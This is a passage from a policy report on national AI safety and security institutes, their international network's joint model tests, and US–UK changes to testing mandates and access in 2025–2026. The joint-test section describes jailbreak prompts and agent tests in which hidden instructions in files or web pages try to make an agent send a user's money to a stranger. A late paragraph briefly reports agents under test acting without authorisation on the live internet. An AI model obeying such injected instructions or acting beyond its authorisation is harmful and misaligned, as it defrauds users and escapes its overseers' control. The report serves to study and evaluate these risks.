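The main counterargument is that the AI Office does not need to rely on companies' goodwill. The Schwartz Reisman Institute described a body that could demand documents on how a company had trained and tested a model, and could restrict, recall or withdraw a model that posed a serious risk. The Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself and require the developer to provide access. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses, whereas Britain dropped its request for model weights when companies refused in 2023.

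Araujo and colleagues think companies cooperate with governments partly because they fear stricter laws. If so, voluntary access depends on the threat of legislation, and the EU has carried out that threat. The threat becomes less credible the longer a government goes without legislating, and Britain had been promising restraint since 2023.

But these powers are limited. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models only in August 2026, so for its first two years the office had no more power to compel a developer than the British institute did. The Commission may evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating Europe-wide risks. Developers do not need the office's approval before releasing a model, and the Act applies to models they put on the European market. A company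 that disliked the conditions could launch elsewhere first, leaving Europeans without the model but still exposed to some of its risks, such as cyberattacks by users in other countries.

The power to demand access to models does not provide people with the skill to test them. Getting the best performance out of the models was much of the difficulty in the joint British and American tests of 2024. That year, Araujo and colleagues expected the EU, like Canada, to rely on evaluations developed in London and Washington, given its funding, staff and access at the time. Legal powers would improve only its access, and inexperienced testers would learn very little from the models that developers had to hand over.

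## The international network and its joint tests, 2024 to 2026

Few of the new institutes could match the testing skills of those in London and Washington, but an international network offered a way to share that expertise. At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to build one. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), their leaders commended the work of creating or expanding "public and/or government-backed institutions, including AI Safety Institutes". The statement listed steps that cooperation "may include", such as exchanging evaluations, sharing information about models and monitoring AI incidents. It set no deadlines or rules for admission.

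The leaders also left the choice of institution open. In the Seoul Declaration, which the UK government published with the statement, they supported institutes, research programmes and "other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies", which would have included regulators. The UK government's press release that day described the network more narrowly, as bringing together bodies "similar to the UK's AI Safety Institute". In Weyland's terms, Britain presented the signatories' endorsement of a principle as support for a model.

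### Membership as a reason to have an institute

The network's membership changed between the Seoul summit and the first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, and the changes help to test whether governments founded institutes to gain a seat. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that when the United States confirmed the initial members in September, it left out Germany and Italy, which had signed the Seoul statement, and added Kenya, which had not. The other members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. When CSIS compared the ten members that October, neither Kenya nor Australia had clearly said whether it would create an institute.

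The mission statement that members adopted in San Francisco described them as institutes and "government mandated offices" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), so a government could join without having an institute. But joining gives a government a standing reason to found one, at least so that its delegates have somewhere to work. CSIS took the presence of France, Kenya and Australia as a sign that more institutes were coming.

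In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) warned that it might be wasteful for every country to create an institute to join the network. They suggested that regional bodies could represent several countries, as the EU's AI Office already represented Germany and Italy. But they also proposed tiers of membership, with full voting rights only for countries that had an established institute or an equivalent national body. That would have given governments a much stronger incentive to create duplicate institutes.

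Kenya had an institute by the time of the network's 2025 tests, which fits the idea that membership encourages countries to set one up. This is only suggestive, because Kenya may have had plans before it joined. The EU's role may partly explain why Germany and Italy had no seats of their own, but France is also in the EU and had one. France was about to host the next summit, and in May two of its research bodies had announced a programme for evaluating AI.

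If governments founded institutes to become full members of the network, that would be emulation, since the reward was acceptance by their peers. The network also makes later similarities between institutes weaker evidence of imitation, as did the earlier agreement between London and Washington, because the signatories in Seoul had said they wanted "complementarity and interoperability" in their technical methods.

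The network began as a loose arrangement, which Adan, Guest and Araujo thought was closer to a gathering of separate bodies than a single organisation. The United States was its first chair. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), members chose four priorities: research, good practice in testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of more countries. Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million, but this was for research on AI-generated content such as deepfakes, so the joint tests had to rely on what each institute could spare.

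### Three joint tests

Members published three joint tests in nine months. The last row of the table comes from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which used the published reports to record what each institute did.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Second exercise, February 2025 | Third exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan; UK for cyber | Singapore; UK for cyber |
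| Other participants | Other members gave input | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea; US input on cyber | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models, one closed and one open |
| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests, cyber tasks | Agents facing fraud, data leaks and cyber tasks |
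| Institutes recorded as running models | 3 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 9 |

For the second and third exercises, the table lists the models from the Singaporean strand. None of the exercises was a pre-deployment test like those the British and American institutes ran together in late 2024. The first two used models whose weights anyone could download, so the testers didn't need a developer's permission. Members said each time that they were mainly studying how to test, so the exercises are better evidence about the institutes than about the models.

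#### The pilot and two kinds of disagreement

In the pilot, American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same Meta model on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that two of these benchmarks were probably too easy to show differences between leading models. This mattered little, because the teams were checking whether they would get the same scores as one another.

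The American, British and Singaporean teams tested the model on school mathematics problems, showing it eight worked examples and having it reason step by step. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while the American score was 96.4%. The teams exchanged code, read the model's answers together and traced the differences to how each program extracted the final answer and how much text it let the model write. A program will mark correct reasoning as wrong if it looks for the answer in the wrong place or stops the model before it gives one. After the fix, Singapore scored 96.2%, compared with Britain's 94.8%.

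On a reading test the teams differed on purpose. The Americans had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the other two gave it basic ones. The American score was 82.7%, against 77.5% for Singapore and 73.3% for Britain. The score was F1, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the model gave):

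F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the expected answer is two words long, and the model outputs a six-word sentence containing both. The sentence's precision is one third and its recall is 1, so it scores 50% even though the answer is correct. If the tester had told the model to give only the required words, it would have scored 100%. Instructions can therefore change a score a lot without changing the model's ability to understand.

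Singapore's low mathematics score was a mistake that the teams could correct, but the gap in reading scores came from a choice about what to measure. Carefully refining the instructions helps testers find the most a model can do, but not what an ordinary user will get. Two institutes can therefore publish scores almost ten points apart for the same model and both be right, provided they explain what they did.

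#### Judging harmful answers in ten languages

The second exercise added disagreement about what counts as a safe answer. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated more than 6,000 English prompts into nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran both models in all ten languages, and native speakers at the institutes checked the answers.

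The reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, within about 10 to 15 points. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. These comparisons are rough because each language was tested in a single run and most had few reviewers.

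Another AI model also graded every answer, and it disagreed with the human reviewers in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15% of Telugu ones. Most often, it had accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. An institute that relied on the AI grader would therefore have rated the models as safer than one that used human reviewers.

The right answer could also depend on the country. Canada's reviewers, who worked on Cantonese, pointed out that some prompts meant to test respect for copyright used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Refusing those prompts may therefore be unhelpful in Canada, even if it counts as careful in another country.

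#### Testing agents

In the third exercise, members tested AI agents instead of chatbots. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of private information, with about 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools in each language. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained hidden instructions, for example to send the user's money to a stranger.

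*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one. The researchers suggest that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots, since even the best results were lower than those in the worst category of the previous exercise. But these pass rates reflect competence as well as safety. In one group of tasks, an agent that could not work its tools failed the test even if it did nothing dangerous, and about 30% of harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures.

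Two AI judges did worse than the single judge in the second exercise. One disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. They sometimes misread the task itself, for instance by classing a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The testers already knew which tasks were malicious, so the French institute wrote a version of the instructions that did not ask the judges to decide this. The Korean institute tested a model at 11 settings of "temperature", which controls how random its output is, with five runs at each, and found no significant effect on safety. Temperature is therefore a less likely reason for institutes to disagree, at least for that model.

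Britain led the cyber strand, in which Australia and the EU's AI Office also ran tests. The analysis again examined the testing setup as much as the models, including the effects of different prompts and of bugs in the testers' virtual machines.

#### Who learned to test

The joint tests gave newer institutes practice, but not equally. According to Adan and colleagues, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office had no recorded part in running models in February 2025, but all three ran their own tests in July. This is some of the best evidence that skills were spreading. Australia ran tests in both exercises despite having joined the network without an institute. It drew on its national science agency, a university and several private research groups, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*.

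There is no record of Kenya or Canada running models in any exercise. Kenya first checked answers in Kiswahili and later wrote ten fraud and phishing tasks and the tools for them, but Singapore ran those tasks and graded them with its own methods. Adan and colleagues argue that an institute that contributes to an evaluation in this way cannot necessarily carry one out on its own. They also point out that Canada, a rich country, was in much the same position, so a lack of money cannot fully explain these limited roles. Canada may have chosen its role, and the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

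The United States took no part in the third exercise. Adan and colleagues, who looked for publications up to October 2026, found no fourth.

### Software, working groups and staff

Testing software is probably the easiest part of the British approach to copy. Inspect, the British institute's free software, sends tasks to a model, runs the model's tools, handles errors and records what happens. It also includes many public benchmarks. An institute that uses Inspect doesn't have to write all this itself and can run another user's tests with little extra work.

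The Americans adopted Inspect for their own evaluations in 2024, after founding their institute. The network used both Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot in the pilot, partly to see how well they worked together, and Korea AISI lists both as joint-testing tools. Singapore kept to Moonshot for the strands it led in 2025. Taking part in a joint test that uses Inspect is much weaker evidence of uptake than choosing it for one's own work, as the Americans did.

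The adoption of Inspect is still one of the better cases for learning, because an engineer can download the software and know within days whether it is useful, while an official cannot easily find out whether a safety institute has made the public safer. But adopting Inspect is weak evidence of why a government founded an institute, since a university or company could use the same software.

Working groups spread practice more slowly, through regular contact. MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* describes Singapore as co-leader of the network's track on testing and evaluation. During the pilot, technical staff from the three lead institutes met every week. In 2025, Singapore sent the other institutes detailed guides for grading answers. After the second exercise, members asked it to keep the AI judges' grades separate from the sheets that human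 reviewers filled in, so that the grades would not influence the reviewers. Singapore did so for the third exercise, a change to the testing method rather than to any institute.

Staff exchanges could carry the practical knowledge that documents leave out. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, called them crucial. It discussed *Weaving a Safety Net*, a report that the think tank The Future Society published before the San Francisco meeting. Governments mostly wrote staff exchanges into bilateral agreements, such as the one between Britain and Canada. *Safer together* also proposed that institutes recognise one another's evaluations, so that a developer would not have to repeat a test in every country. The pilot results show that this would first require much more work, since three capable teams could not initially agree on a school mathematics score.

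### What Britain and America should share

The British and American institutes had access to unreleased models, which gave them information that no other member could easily get. Thurnherr (2025) proposed a way to decide what they should share with the network. If sharing something would be useful, the two institutes should ask whether it is commercially sensitive and whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or threaten national security. If the answer to both questions is no, they should share it. If either answer is yes, they should keep it from the network, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They should decide uncertain cases individually.

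| Thurnherr's advice | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | How to set up and run an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software such as Inspect; definitions of AI incidents |
| Decide case by case | Early research; risk forecasts; detailed test methods; results from tests of released models; pre-deployment results once the model is out |
| Withhold from the network | Pre-deployment results before release; access to unreleased models; model weights and other company secrets; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

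The main argument for withholding is that companies give access voluntarily and may stop cooperating if they cannot control where their secrets go. Adan, Guest and Araujo had made the same point about test results. They thought the network could reduce the risk with secure channels like those used by national financial intelligence units. They also saw a benefit in telling institutes without access to models what the others had found.

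Thurnherr's scheme is a sensible way to protect access, but it would give other governments more help in copying the British institute than in deciding whether to. They would receive full instructions for building an institute, but the results that might show whether one is worthwhile would reach them late, in part or not at all. Thurnherr does suggest sharing "institutional learnings", and frank accounts of what had gone wrong in London would help, if officials were willing to give them.

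Thurnherr warns that too much sharing could create a research "monoculture", in which every institute relies on the same methods and so makes the same mistakes. In the pilot, the teams discovered a problem with Singapore's mathematics score because they had each written their own tests and got different results. If all three had used the same faulty program, they would have agreed on the wrong number and taken the agreement as confirmation.

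In July 2026 the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, except about details such as biological or cyber test data and successful jailbreaks. It was answering a question that the network's members had listed as open that February.

### A new name and a shared method

Members of the network met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing, and stressed that public trust helps countries adopt AI. The network's two most experienced members, the British and American institutes, had already dropped "safety" from their own names that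 year.

The American and British governments described the network's purpose differently. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American institute claimed to have founded the network and said it took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Britain spoke of trust and shared science. The two could still agree on how to run a test, which may be why the network now concentrated on testing methods.

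In February 2026 members published eight points of agreement, set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, and report each evaluation separately and in enough detail for others to repeat it. The purpose of the test should determine how hard evaluators try to draw out a model's abilities. Evaluators should also check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, and estimate uncertainty. Headline findings should make sense to non-specialists, and tests should account for different languages and cultures. Most of this is ordinary good scientific practice, which members could accept without giving anything up.

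The five questions they left open were harder:

- Does an evaluation need a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm?
- What should evaluators put first when money and time are short?
- What should they publish, and what should they keep back?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it?

#### Pooled evidence or one member's method?

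The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. It is for "third-party evaluators", meaning testers independent of the developer, and covers automated tests of language models. If members had pooled their evidence, we would expect the document to compare their results and explain which practices had made tests more reliable. If they had endorsed one member's method, most of the advice would come from that member's earlier work.

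The network's guidance draws heavily on American work. Members wrote that they had built on existing guidance, "most notably" NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the American institute had released for comment earlier in the year. They took their three principles for designing a test, comparability, realism and control of costs, from that draft and referred readers to it for more detail in nearly every part of the document. NIST had already said in February that the emerging consensus reflected much of its institute's work, and the guidance supports that claim, though NIST had an interest in making it.

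Other members added to the American base. The advice on drawing out a model's abilities relies on British work. It recommends that evaluators use a handful of questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for improving the prompts and settings, and the rest for a final test that they have not seen. Otherwise they may tune their instructions to particular questions and overestimate what the model can do. Singapore supplied material on testing AI applications for businesses and on using AI judges. The section on reading logs draws on a joint British and American paper. The bibliography also lists the EU's code of practice, but nothing published by the Australian, Canadian, French, Japanese, Kenyan or Korean institutes.

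The guidance also lists none of the three joint tests. This is partly excusable because it excludes tests of safeguards and agents, the main subjects in 2025. But it does cover automated tests like the pilot, and the findings about AI judges are directly relevant. Some of its advice matches what members had found, such as keeping full logs, recording every setting and checking AI judges against people. Staff who had worked on the joint tests may well have contributed those lessons. Since the guidance does not trace the advice to those results, a reader cannot tell whether members learned it from their tests or found it in the American draft.

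The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, although members had made this a priority in San Francisco. Interpreting results means judging danger from test scores, and governments with different views of AI risk would find that much harder to agree on than technical details such as how to label log files.

Members other than the main contributors were more visible in the papers that accompanied the guidance. Canada wrote the paper on openness and Singapore wrote one on testing whole systems, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France advised evaluators with few resources to ask first what decision a test would inform, and to start with light tests that show whether a deeper study is worthwhile. That advice suits small institutes better than the British example does. The members planned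 to write guidance on agents next.

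## London and Washington change mandates and access, 2025 to 2026

The British and American institutes shaped most of the network's guidance. After they tested Claude and o1 together in 2024, their governments renamed them and rewrote parts of their mandates. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to temporarily withhold new models from British testers.

### Two new names

Britain renamed its institute first. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It also promised closer work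 with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later, the government wrote in *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025) that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". This fairly describes most of the early evaluations but not the mandate. The founding paper of 2023 had also covered societal harms, and the institute had tested a model for bias. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had also invited grant applications on such subjects. Opinio Juris later noted that the institute's public materials had replaced "societal impacts" with the vaguer "societal resilience".

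Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for dealing with these harms. Kyle (2025) replied to this sort of criticism in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, writing that other parts of the department were working on bias. Meyer also thought the institute no longer seemed to be studying loss of control, but Kyle's letter suggests otherwise. Kyle warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the government must not ignore this. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

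The American change followed on 3 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. CAISI would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models, but it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The department also gave it jobs that served American industry and foreign policy: checking foreign AI systems for hidden back doors, following the international competition in AI, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

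| | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What replaced "safety" in the name | Security | Standards and innovation |
| Narrowed in the mandate | No focus on bias or free speech | Focus on "demonstrable" risks to national security |
| Added to the mandate | Criminal misuse; a leading role in testing models from any country | Foreign models, AI competition, resistance to foreign regulation |
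| Leadership | The chair stayed | The first director had left in February |
| Testing of models | Continued | Continued |

American commentators disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from reducing long-term risk to speed and global competition. Carvao is more accurate about the stated mandate, since no British or earlier American document had included fighting foreign regulation among a safety institute's tasks, but MacKenzie proved mostly right about the testing.

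### Staff and testing after the change

The American institute lost more people in early 2025 than the British one, though fewer than the first reports implied. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST's probationary staff expected to lose their jobs at any moment, and described the institute as "gutted". Fortune (2025) reported planned cuts of up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees and called the institute "effectively done for".

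CAISI survived, and Paul Christiano was still its head of AI safety in mid-2026, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That article, in the AI policy publication Transformer, ranked CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. In September 2025, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The House Science Committee (2026), in a paper for a January 2026 hearing, described CAISI as testing the most advanced American and foreign models. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, agreed at the hearing that CAISI could use more resources.

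Much of this was missing from the official priorities. In a presentation that March, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas as spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing models before release was not on the list, although it could come under secure deployment. This is almost the reverse of decoupling, because the government had dropped the institute's name and much of its official purpose while the staff carried on with the work the original institute was meant to do.

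### Who influenced whom

Britain was first to change the name, but the policy change began in Washington when Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris, held the same week as the Munich conference, that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios (2025). Britain then joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Meyer thought Britain was falling into lockstep with Trump, and Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) also described the new name as part of an effort to align with the Americans.

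No British official said so publicly, and the government had some reasons of its own. In his letter, Kyle cited a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security, and argued that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. The government had just published a plan for growth through AI, and on the day of the renaming it announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. Britain's security agencies had also been close to the project since the 2023 taskforce.

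The trend in capabilities could justify more work on security, but not giving up the work on bias, because it had no bearing on whether biased systems were still doing harm. Kyle said the reason was a tidier division of labour inside the department. That is possible, but the timing makes American influence more likely than not. Any such influence was probably mild coercion. Britain's institute relied on American companies for nearly all the models it tested, so ministers had good reason to describe the institute in terms Washington would accept.

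There is much less evidence of influence in the other direction. Lutnick did not take the word "security" from the British name, copy the criminal misuse team or cite Britain as an example, and the Trump administration had its own objections to the idea of AI safety. Opinio Juris reports that NIST told scientists working with the institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. London and Washington also proposed a new name for the international network. The other members rejected it at first, but the network dropped "safety" from its name that December. The head of the Korean institute remarked that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

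### Mythos and the agreements of May 2026

Washington became interested in testing again in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model very good at finding flaws in software. An attacker with such a model could look for ways into banks, power companies or government networks far faster than defenders could close them. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI* said Mythos triggered the change of policy and that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using the model. It also attributed the change to growing concern about AI among voters of both parties and the departure of David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI. Mythos also caused alarm abroad and prompted a debate in Germany.

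In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which in effect blacklisted the company. Two months later, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House was writing guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's new models anyway and was considering a formal government role in vetting every new model before release. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described another plan, under which the Pentagon would test models before federal, state or local governments used them.

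On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let government testers evaluate models before and after release and do related research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI strategy. All five companies kept the right to refuse.

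NIST gave more detail about the testing than it had in 2024. Developers often supplied versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers measure what a model can do if someone defeats its safeguards, without first having to defeat them. The agreements also allowed tests on classified systems, and specialists from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a standing group on national security.

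By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST did not list them, so outsiders cannot tell how many took place before release, how long they lasted or whether a developer changed anything as a result. CAISI could hardly have done most of this work in the few weeks since the Mythos announcement, so the total supports the view in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the institute had kept testing after its renaming. In 2026 the White House took an interest again, and three more developers joined.

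That interest did little to help CAISI. In April the White House had removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that this was partly because Burns had worked at Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned in July after three months, leaving the head of NIST temporarily in charge, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. Transformer also found that the Commerce Department had removed details of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website in May without explanation.

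### A secret framework for voluntary testing

On 2 June, after abandoning an earlier signing, Trump signed the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it he still rejected "overly burdensome regulation", but he told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. According to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the three agencies had 60 days to do this, to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and to design a voluntary framework for companies.

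The order allows the government to have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that the abandoned draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The later version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the three agencies had to consult. CAISI was not one of those agencies, although it had the agreements and the experience.

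A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to the White House, arguing that CAISI's findings helped American researchers and had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He was willing to leave the new work with the NSA but wanted CAISI to do its own work alongside it and publish where possible.

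The administration also showed that it could stop a release. In June the Commerce Department used its export controls against Anthropic, and the company withdrew its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the White House then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of White House-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's model a few days before the withdrawal. According to Transformer, though, the test results hardly affected the decision, which came out of a contest for influence among the president's advisers.

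Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House did not publish it. Officials also would not say who had read it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as a test of models' hacking abilities. *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) added that it would cover only closed models, which their developers keep under tight control. Leaving out open models would be strange, since a developer cannot recall one once people have downloaded it.

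The framework was still secret on 10 September, CBS News reported. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month, but the White House cyber office later declined to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There is a case for keeping the tests themselves secret, and Britain keeps its methods secret too, but it published its institute's purpose, functions and limits on the day the institute opened. Unless the United States publishes the same information about its framework, other governments cannot copy it or learn from it.

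### Did Washington arrive at the same function by itself?

The Trump administration disliked the US institute's original mandate, had no one whose approval it would win by keeping the institute, and had a convenient opportunity to close it in early 2025. A year later, the administration wanted government testers to examine frontier models before release. Officials cited concerns about hackers and infrastructure, and the British example played no visible part in their reasoning. This is good evidence that the need for such testing is real and that governments can recognize it without admiring Britain.

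Trump's officials inherited a working team, two agreements with developers, and testing methods that the Americans had partly developed with British software and colleagues. All of these came from the period when Washington and London were building their institutes together. The administration decided independently that testing mattered, but a government without these resources might have responded to Mythos differently, for instance by leaving the matter to its intelligence agencies.

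Washington also chose a different design for the new work. In 2023 Britain put testing in a small technical institute that published some of its findings. In 2026 the White House put a finance ministry, a spy agency and a cybersecurity agency in charge of its framework and kept the benchmarks classified. It had also recently used export controls to force a model off the market. Participation was officially voluntary for companies, but The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report in which two people familiar with the matter disputed that it was. In Weyland's terms, Washington returned to the principle that governments should test frontier models but moved away from the British model for doing so.

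Some people in Washington looked to Britain. Transformer found that the British institute had more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, which was about $15 million for the year. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic issued with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none that CAISI had. The comparison is not entirely fair, because companies choose what to publish and some American findings may be classified. But developers were now crediting British testers with finding weaknesses in named models, the kind of evidence that was missing in 2023 and 2024. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, told Transformer that it would be good if America could do what the British institute does.

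A bill the House Science Committee (2026) considered in June would establish CAISI in law as the "Center for AI Security and Innovation". It would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most the House's budget rules then allowed, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Another draft would authorise $100 million. Congress would clearly be learning from results if it acted on these proposals because of what British testers found, but so far the shocks of 2026 seem to have persuaded lawmakers more than the British record has.

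### The dispute over British access

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a new version of its restricted model, without giving the British institute access, despite the institute's growing reputation. The company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to include more partners at home and abroad. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it had no access, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

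On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, published by the trade publication ITPro, Ross Kelly (2026) wrote that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute for the second time in a month.

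According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House's main reason was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This makes some sense, because if a new model can find unknown flaws in government networks, each additional organisation that holds it adds some risk until defenders repair the flaws. But a British test could also have helped the defenders, since British testers had been finding weaknesses that others had missed.

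A senior official gave Politico a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", and added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The second statement is hard to reconcile with the British findings that OpenAI and Anthropic had published for their models earlier in the year, unless British testers had always received access after the Americans and nobody had disclosed it. The June order may be a better explanation. It gave the American government a claim to see a model up to 30 days before other partners, which could easily leave British testers no time before the release.

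Another possible reason for caution had appeared in July, when the British institute disclosed that AI agents it was testing had acted without authorisation on the live internet. Testing can be dangerous if a model can act outside the test, and a government might reasonably ask how a foreign laboratory contains the models it receives. However, the reported explanations for the White House's request did not mention the incident, and American developers had similar trouble with their own agents that summer.

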